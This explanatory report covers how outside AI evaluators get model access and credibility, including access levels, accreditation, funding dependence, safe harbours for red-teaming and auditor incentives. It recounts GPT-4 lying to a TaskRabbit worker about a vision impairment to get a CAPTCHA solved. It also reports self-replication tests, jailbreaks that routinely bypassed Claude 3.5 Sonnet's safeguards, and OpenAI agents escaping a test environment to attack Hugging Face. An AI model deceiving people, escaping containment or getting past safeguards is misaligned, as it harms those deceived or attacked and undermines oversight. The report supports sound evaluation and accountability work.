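# How outside evaluators of AI models gain access and credibility

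## What an outside evaluator of AI models needs

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models it did not train, or reviews claims about their safety. Developers are the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They also test their own models and publish some of the results in "system cards", reports released alongside new models. Outside evaluators have tested unreleased models since 2022, at first only by invitation.

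Such a test is usually called an evaluation. It measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, or what it tends to do, such as deceive its user under pressure. A pre-release test is an evaluation done before users get the model. An audit is more formal. The auditor checks the developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the developer's own published promises.

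### Why a developer's own tests leave doubt

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI to argue that AI companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, gives two reasons, both of which apply even if everyone at the company is honest. The first is that developers can miss risks, because they cannot foresee every way their systems might do harm outside the company and because a close-knit team tends to talk itself out of its doubts. The second is that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release has a financial interest in saying yes, since it loses ground to rivals if it says no, and safety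 staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators, which stand to gain if developers take the advice. But the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts much of the paper's argument. Its August 2025 report listed three things an outsider can do. The first is to confirm the developer's results, by re-running the same tests or checking whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Re-running tests often reveals scoring mistakes, or a model that answers differently when a question is slightly reworded. The second is to investigate the same question with its own methods. The third is to provide expertise the developer lacks, for instance in classified subjects. This expertise is useful but adds less credibility, because the outsider is then helping to build the developer's test rather than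 checking it.

Some evidence suggests that outside testing changes what reaches the public. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them, which no single company's safety team can do.

The Forum insists that outside testing complements internal testing and does not replace it. This position suits developers, but it is hard to dispute at present. Internal teams know their systems far better, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders often get little access, information or time. They rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days. A bad outside check may even be worse than none if people trust it. The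 Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

### Who the evaluators are

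The field is small. Brundage and colleagues put it at a few hundred full-time staff worldwide.

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started in 2022. It tests how far AI agents can get on long tasks without human intervention, and whether they might act in ways nobody intended. It had about 35 employees in 2026, and Business Standard reported that it received commitments of around $71 million over six months. Barnes has said the shortage is of qualified people, not money.

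Other evaluators specialise. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds automated tools for overseeing models and examines their internal workings. Developers have used those tools on their own models, including Claude 4, according to Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a fundraising page. Apollo Research looks for deception, especially "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. It used to be a nonprofit, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission in its legal form, and setting up a team to build safety products. Faculty in London and Scale AI in San Francisco are ordinary commercial firms that offer testing alongside other services.

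Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it much larger than any of the nonprofits. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and has substantially fewer resources.

People in the field call all outside evaluators "third parties", but *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines the term more strictly. A first party assesses itself, a second party works under contract to the organisation it assesses, and a third party has no contract with that organisation. Most evaluations that involve unreleased models or confidential material take place under privately negotiated contracts with the developer, so by this definition they are second-party work. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear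 in practice.

### Four needs that can come apart

To produce findings that others can rely on, an evaluator needs access to the model and to relevant information about it. It also needs competence that people outside the field can recognise. Others must be able to inspect its method and judge whether the test supports the conclusion. The evaluator must also be free to publish its findings, even when the developer would rather it didn't.

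An arrangement can easily supply some of these and not the rest. Suppose a laboratory of respected virologists wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer gives the laboratory a month with the unreleased model, including a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The virologists write their own questions and keep them secret, but they sign a contract that requires the developer's approval for anything they publish. They have excellent access and are clearly competent. The public gets only one line in a system card, saying that outside experts found no serious cause for concern. Readers can't tell what the experts asked or whether the contract would have let them report something worse.

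Now suppose there is no contract. The virologists test the released model through the same interface as any paying customer, describe their method in full and publish what they like. But the model refuses most of their questions, so their report does not answer their original question. A refusal does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses when asked plainly.

Or suppose the developer gives the full month, without conditions, to two graduate students who publish everything. Their work may be as good as the virologists', but a minister who has to act on it cannot know that, and the developer can dismiss it.

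There were good reasons for the secrecy in the first version. A published list of questions about dangerous viruses could help someone who wants to cause harm, and a developer that had seen the test could train its next model to pass it. Qualified reviewers can still inspect a method in confidence, but that helps only if the public has some reason to trust the reviewers, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

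### How much of the model an evaluator sees

Evaluators describe access with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the definitions that most later work uses. Two other terms matter here: a model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the internal values it computes while handling a particular input.

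| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Sets of test questions; attempts to trick the model by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Attacks that use this information as a guide |
| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to train the model further | Much stronger automated attacks; study of the model's internal mechanisms; extra training to bring out hidden abilities |
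| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model; better-aimed tests |

White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an evaluator may have a lot of it and no access to the model's internals, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing has limits that more effort cannot remove. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the evaluator has to guess which ones matter. The evaluator also cannot distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of filters the developer has placed around it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

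Giving evaluators a model's weights risks theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues report, however, that most evaluators still had only black-box access as of late 2025. Labels like "black-box" and "white-box" are rather coarse, and work since 2025 has tried to replace them with more exact levels of access.

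When evaluators get access also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research argued that September that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Accreditation, certification, registration and licensing

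Recognised competence usually means that an official body has vouched for the evaluator, but the terms for this are confusing. Certification is a statement that a product, a company's management system or, in some schemes, a person meets a standard. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that the organisation doing the certifying or testing is competent and impartial. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), quotes the international definition, which ties accreditation to "specific conformity assessment activities", so an accreditation to check one kind of thing is no evidence of skill at checking another.

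In Britain, for example, the national accreditation body, UKAS, was running a pilot by September 2025 to accredit organisations that certify AI management systems against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). UKAS vouches for the certifier and the certifier vouches for the company's management system, so a company could be certified even if no one involved has tested its models for dangerous abilities.

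Registration and licensing govern who may do the work. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) explains how they differ for American occupations. Registration may require only that people give the state their name, address and a description of their services, with no proof of training. A licence reserves both the job title and the work for people who meet the state's requirements, which a regulator can enforce. Certification of a person protects only the title, so others may still do the same work under a different one.

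Officials do not use the terms consistently. Many American states call nursing assistants "certified", but the assistants cannot work without the certificate, which makes it a licence. The British roadmap uses "professional registration" for a scheme that does assess skill. A scheme's requirements and the consequences of ignoring them are therefore a safer guide than its name.

A laboratory can hold all of these credentials and still have no model to test, unless a developer agrees to give it access or a law requires the developer to do so.

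### Three kinds of dependence

An outside evaluator depends most immediately on the developer's permission. Developers mostly take part voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. An evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and Brundage and colleagues think this may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to. How much this matters depends on what else the evaluator does. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. The same loss would probably threaten the existence of an organisation that only ran pre-release tests.

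Evaluators also depend on their funders. Many evaluators are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this could make them financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. The standard example of this problem comes from financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from advising it, so a harsh audit would have put both sums at risk. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it openly accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, though if the free use stopped, METR would have to find the money to replace it or do less.

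Finally, evaluators depend on governments, which can block access to a model even when the developer and evaluator both want to proceed. Chinese law requires companies to store important data inside the country and obtain approval before sending it abroad, which can shut out a foreign auditor working remotely. American export controls and reviews of foreign investment can likewise block foreign access to American models. Public funding does not remove these dependencies. AISI, a British body, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies have agreed to it, and it also needs the US government not to object.

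## Testing by invitation, 2022 to 2024

Auditors in most industries can see information that companies normally keep private. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit systems, mostly American, for things ranging from children's toys to company accounts, and found some access of this kind in all of them. Inspectors can read a nursing home's clinical records, for example. People who wanted to audit AI systems had no equivalent right, and Raji and colleagues considered this the most serious weakness of AI auditing. When HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, hired an outside auditor, the auditor read the documentation for one of its assessments but did not independently test the company's models or data.

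AI auditors had no accreditation scheme, unlike auditors in the established systems where a company picks and pays its own outside auditor. There was also no agreement about what a good AI audit involved, and auditors had little legal protection. For example, New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers adverts received a cease-and-desist letter.

Raji and colleagues warned that an outside audit may be no better than self-assessment if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has little obligation to act on the result. They were writing mainly about hiring tools, facial recognition and online platforms. Except for the payment, their description fits the first outside tests of advanced language models quite well.

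### ARC Evals and GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for faults in the model. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had probably influenced which risks they noticed, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

One of the testers was METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR's founder, Barnes, had left OpenAI that summer. She later told TIME that she had wanted a neutral organisation to develop tests of AI models, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

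ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could spread without human help, by earning money, renting computers and copying itself onto them. A language model only produces text, so the testers connected it to a simple program that ran the code it wrote, returned the results and let it delegate work to copies of itself. They then looked at whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

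The testers broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as tricking a particular person into giving up a password, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

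ARC Evals tested only early versions of GPT-4 and found them, overall, ineffective at replicating themselves and gathering resources. The final model could take in more text at once and solved some problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC Evals also could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks in question. OpenAI wrote that judging these abilities reliably would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting for either.

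The public first read about the test in a short passage of OpenAI's system card. In August 2023, ARC Evals published a much fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which described 12 tasks and four AI agents. One agent used a pre-release GPT-4, two used the released version, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. The models sometimes refused a task. Because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness, a human overseer would replace the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one run of the password-stealing task, the overseer had to do this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The agent still went wrong early on, because it researched a different person with the same name as the volunteer victim.

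The agents managed only the easiest tasks. This is good evidence that those particular agents were far from being able to spread on their own, which is considerably harder than the tasks they failed. The results are weaker evidence about the underlying models. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that better tools or further training could produce more dangerous agents from the same models, and that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation. They published their method but kept the agents' code private, so other researchers could not repeat the tests exactly.

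### METR's warning about its own role

In December 2023 ARC Evals separated from ARC and took the name METR. By March 2024 it had 20 employees and, according to TIME, was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. The British government had worked with it, and Barack Obama had mentioned it in a statement about President Biden's executive order on AI. Some people thought of METR as an official auditor.

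Barnes (2024) wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. She described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under non-disclosure agreements, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and the companies had made no formal commitment to consider those findings when deciding on a release. METR also did not have enough access for a proper evaluation. There is little reason to doubt this account, since an evaluator gains nothing obvious by playing down its own importance.

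It also means OpenAI's description of the GPT-4 test, however candid, was the only one the public was sure to get. If ARC Evals had found something alarming, OpenAI would have decided whether to mention it.

Developers could also stop inviting evaluators. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found no sign of special access after that. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the company brought METR back later in 2024 to assess an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR still wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

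Evaluators had problems with the tests themselves as well as with access. "The evals are not ready," METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that spring. Governments and companies were already making plans that relied on such tests.

### Two governments begin testing

The British government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued for a state evaluator partly on the grounds that nobody outside the companies could verify their test results. It also argued that only governments can test for some national security threats, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

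The institute was not a regulator and had no power to demand access to a model. It would take no responsibility for release decisions. Companies including Google DeepMind agreed to work with it voluntarily.

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. Several partners, including METR, Apollo Research and Faculty, came from the small group that already evaluated AI models. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and would publish only some results. It described its work as a "secondary check" and gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy.

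Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced an American institute at the same summit, Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and CAISI has since replaced it. NIST had tested facial recognition software for years. Raji and colleagues had praised it for having companies run their models through a special interface, which lets NIST test a model without the company handing it over. They also pointed out that, despite its years of testing, NIST had not measured whether error rates differed between racial groups until 2019. Some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The problem came to attention only through Gender Shades, an audit by outside researchers.

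In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The arrangement was firmer than METR's because it covered future models and not just one. But the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute would have had little recourse if a company had changed its mind.

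### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes first published a joint test in November 2024, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had access to the model for a limited period before its release on 22 October. They tried out their tests on a practice set of tasks, fixed whatever was unfairly holding the model back, and then ran the full set. Anthropic received the initial findings before the release, and the institutes published them on 19 November, four weeks after it.

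Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST highlighted these results, among others, in its summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% |
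| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% solved | 29% |
| Improving another AI model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% |

Some of these differences mean very little. The gap in the first row, for instance, is one challenge out of 40. To avoid underestimating the new Claude model, the institutes had designed their AI agents to work especially well with Claude models, which may have disadvantaged the OpenAI models. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the new model might have done better with a larger budget.

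The clearest finding was that the safeguards could be bypassed. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American institute used only publicly available jailbreaks, and they worked in most cases. The British institute also used some of its own and could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

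US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and told readers not to treat them as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. Readers still learned far more than they had about GPT-4, including which public test sets US AISI had used, how the agents worked, how the model scored and how uncertain the scores were. The institutes published under their own names and included results that Anthropic might have preferred to leave out.

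The largest omission was in biology. The British institute tested the model on biology but published nothing about it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its findings were reassuring. The American institute reported that the model did worse than human experts on most of a public set of biology questions, but sometimes better when it could use specialist software. In the British test, 32 of the 47 cybersecurity challenges were also private.

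The institutes went on to test OpenAI's o1 together before its release that December.

### Testing without permission

Researchers without an invitation could test a model as ordinary users after its release. This gave them only black-box access and could break the developer's rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of service of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The terms for popular AI systems generally prohibited jailbreaking and other attempts to get around safeguards. These rules were meant to prevent misuse, but a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon has to make the same request as a criminal. The company could then close the researcher's account without giving a reason.

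Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

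Evaluators also worried about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get around technical protections. It was unclear how far either law applied to tricking a chatbot. But security researchers had already faced legal action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and OpenAI had accused the New York Times of hacking its models in a copyright case between them.

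According to Longpre and colleagues, the uncertainty led researchers to choose safer topics, delay publication or share their findings only with friends. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. The companies' access programmes were not much help, since applicants might never hear back and knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to improve their chances. This evidence is rather informal, as it comes from conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues. The authors admit that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, and they also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. It is therefore hard to say how much research the uncertainty prevented.

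They asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and keeping dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Computer security already had protections of this kind. The second, a technical safe harbour, was not to suspend these testers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal.

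To keep criminals from gaining legal protection by claiming to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues proposed that it depend on what a person had actually done, so that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. For accounts, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This seems workable, but as they acknowledged, a developer could still leave out its critics by agreeing to work with only a few such bodies. The developer's promises also would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and generating certain images is illegal whatever the purpose.

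Before the paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear which activities this included. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbours, but only for traditional security problems such as account break-ins, and both reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

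Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop of researchers, companies and officials, where many speakers renewed the call for safe harbours. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, explained that existing protections covered searching for security flaws but still needed to cover bias and harmful outputs explicitly. He also asked for real examples of abandoned research to help persuade lawmakers.

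In late 2026 there still appears to be no general American law that protects this kind of testing. Researchers without an invitation mostly have to rely on each developer's own policy, which the developer can change.

Developers also had difficulty deciding which evaluators to let in. Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's work with outside testers, told the workshop that the number of evaluators was growing but there was no clear framework for knowing which to trust, or on which subjects.

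## Accrediting evaluators, and who pays them, from 2025

Other industries have long dealt with Ahmad's problem of knowing which testers to trust by having a separate body check the testers. From 2025, researchers, nonprofits and audit firms pressed for something similar in AI. Most of their proposals concern the evaluator's competence, and fewer deal with the fact that the developer usually chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays it. Yet the best experiment on this conflict of interest found that qualified auditors misreported on a large scale when the companies they audited chose and paid them.

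### How accreditation works

Suppose a shop wants a laboratory to test whether the paint on a toy contains too much lead. The shop can't check the result itself, so it looks for a laboratory accredited by a body such as UKAS in Britain or the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States.

A laboratory applies for accreditation to do particular tests, such as measuring lead in paint by a named method. The accreditation body sends assessors, including someone who knows that kind of chemistry. They read the laboratory's procedures, watch staff run the test and trace old results back through the records. The laboratory must fix any faults they find. The accreditation body then publishes a list of the approved tests, checks the laboratory regularly, and can suspend or withdraw its approval. Accreditation bodies also inspect one another under international agreements, so a buyer in one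 country can usually rely on a laboratory in another.

The assessors work from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to look for anything that could bias its work, including its owners and sources of income, and to keep commercial pressure from affecting its results. The laboratory may still take money from the company whose product it tests, and commercial laboratories normally do.

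The laboratory must also validate its methods by showing that each test measures what it is supposed to measure. It can run the test on paint with a known amount of lead, compare the result with that of another trusted method, or change the conditions slightly to see whether the result changes. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, because a sample measured at 88 parts per million, give or take 5, could be above a limit of 90. Where possible, it must compare its results with those of other laboratories. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories without telling them the answer, then checks which results are inaccurate.

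### Applying laboratory rules to AI models

An AI evaluator could easily meet some of the requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, such as keeping good records, declaring conflicts of interest and calculating a margin of error. When the American institute found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of 40 cybersecurity challenges, the margin of error from chance alone was about 15 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how much better the model would have done with better tools or more attempts, and there is no good formula for that. The standard allows an estimate based on experience when a rigorous calculation is impossible, so the lack of a formula would not rule out accreditation, but the quality of the estimate would depend on the evaluator's judgement.

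Validating the methods is harder. Chemists can test a method on paint made with a known amount of lead, but nobody can make a model with a known ability to help an amateur produce a virus, at least not one that everyone would accept as a fair sample. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative about any setting other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She thinks the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

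The shortage of reference samples also makes it hard to compare laboratories. An organiser could give several evaluators the same model and see whether they agreed, but they might all agree because they had all failed to bring out the same ability. It could instead train a model to have a particular hidden skill and see who found it. That would be a real proficiency test, though a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training. NIST has started a programme that might help a little. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it offers standardised evaluations on "blind" data, which the models' makers have not seen. This addresses the problem of developers training for the test, but it does not provide a model whose true abilities are known in advance.

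A report under ISO/IEC 17025 has to state that its results apply only to the items tested, but developers replace their models every few months and can change a model's instructions or filters without changing its name. The laboratory would keep its accreditation, which belongs to it and not to the model. But its methods may go out of date, since a set of challenges that is hard for one generation of models can be easy for the next. A laboratory that tests AI models would therefore probably need a "flexible scope", which accreditation bodies can grant to let a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits without applying again each time.

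It is unclear whether any laboratory was accredited to test advanced AI models by late 2026, but the people calling for accreditation wrote as if none was. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a formal accreditation process for AI auditors, and described safety claims about AI as still resting entirely on tests by developers or by assessors the developers had chosen. The European think tank interface had wanted the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme, partly so that developers would feel confident about sharing information with evaluators. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list accreditation among the ways governments could build up the field. A laboratory may well be accredited for ordinary software testing, but that accreditation would not cover advanced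 models.

### What a management-system certificate shows

Companies can already get accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These systems consist of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that a company uses to govern its AI.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what the certifiers must do. It adds rules for AI, such as what auditors need to know about it, to an older standard that covers certifiers of all management systems. Under the older standard, a certifier cannot advise a company on the same system it certifies, and it has to return every year and repeat the full audit every three years.

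Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an American assessment firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Such a certificate shows that, when the auditors came, the part of the business it covers was using a management system that met the standard. The auditors might confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, that a named person is responsible for it, and that the records are in order, but they would not repeat the test.

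*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a company with excellent paperwork whose hiring model still produces biased results. Shea Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to point out what a management certificate leaves out, but he is right about it.

UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has formed a consortium on AI with the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification firms. IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, has joined it. The consortium's stated aims include making AI evaluation more rigorous, but an agreed test is still a long way off.

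### The American institute chooses Scale AI

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute took a quicker route and authorised the company Scale AI to evaluate models. Scale AI announced that its research laboratory and the institute would develop new tests together, and that Scale would run them for any developer willing to take part. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could test its model once and share the results with a network of government institutes in ten countries.

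The arrangement had practical advantages. Scale had experience from helping to create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. The government would not have to build and staff an expensive testing operation. Smaller developers, which the institute might never have had time for, could get their models tested.

But it lacked most of what makes accreditation useful. The announcement named no standard of competence or impartiality that Scale had met, and no process by which a rival could qualify. Testing was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government, so they could withhold bad ones. Scale compared the tests to college-readiness exams, but college applicants usually can't skip the exam and still be admitted.

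Scale's independence was also open to question, because its main business was selling training data to AI developers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. An accredited laboratory with a part-owner like Meta would have had to show how it prevented that owner's interests from influencing its results, including results for the owner's competitors.

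### Making AI assurance a profession

Accreditation applies to organisations. Some people also want rules for the individuals who check AI systems, like those in medicine and law. In December 2023 the new International Association of Algorithmic Auditors set out to write a code of conduct, develop training and eventually certify auditors. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) described the field as having only a handful of reputable firms and no established rules for their work. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), called a supply of qualified auditors the "linchpin" of robust evaluation and recommended more investment in training.

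Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in AI auditing, evaluation, standards or training to find out what a profession would need. The interviewees broadly agreed that an auditor should have technical knowledge, understand the law and have experience managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each was necessary and who should certify auditors. Some thought technical standards would make audits more consistent, while others had found that standards narrowed what auditors examined. They also saw a risk that certification would not make practice consistent enough to improve it.

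Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks because auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing a social network. Separate tracks also seem sensible for advanced models, since testing for biological risk has little in common with testing for deception. Fifteen interviews are enough to show that practitioners disagree, but not whether certified auditors do better work, and there is little evidence on that either way.

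Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* puts more weight on overseeing assurers after they qualify than on exams. The Partnership, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, wants professional bodies to keep public registers, regularly reassess assurers' skills, investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Assurers might have to let the professional body see confidential client information when it checks their work, and to carry insurance once insurers offer suitable cover.

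These powers would give auditors something to lose. A struck-off doctor can't practise because medicine requires a licence, but an AI auditor who lost membership could keep working unless developers, customers or the law required membership. States have only begun to write such rules, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which MLex (2026) describes as creating standards for auditors.

### Who pays: the Gujarat experiment

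The Indian state of Gujarat got false pollution audits even though its auditors were qualified. From 1996, its High Court required heavily polluting factories to have their air and water pollution audited every year. Each audit team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the state's pollution regulator recertified the teams every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports, but each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

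Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (around $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories both said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in collaboration with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after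 the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these rechecks, paying the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. For particulates, a common air pollutant, those auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the recheck readings were over it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

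| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new system | 39% | 14% |

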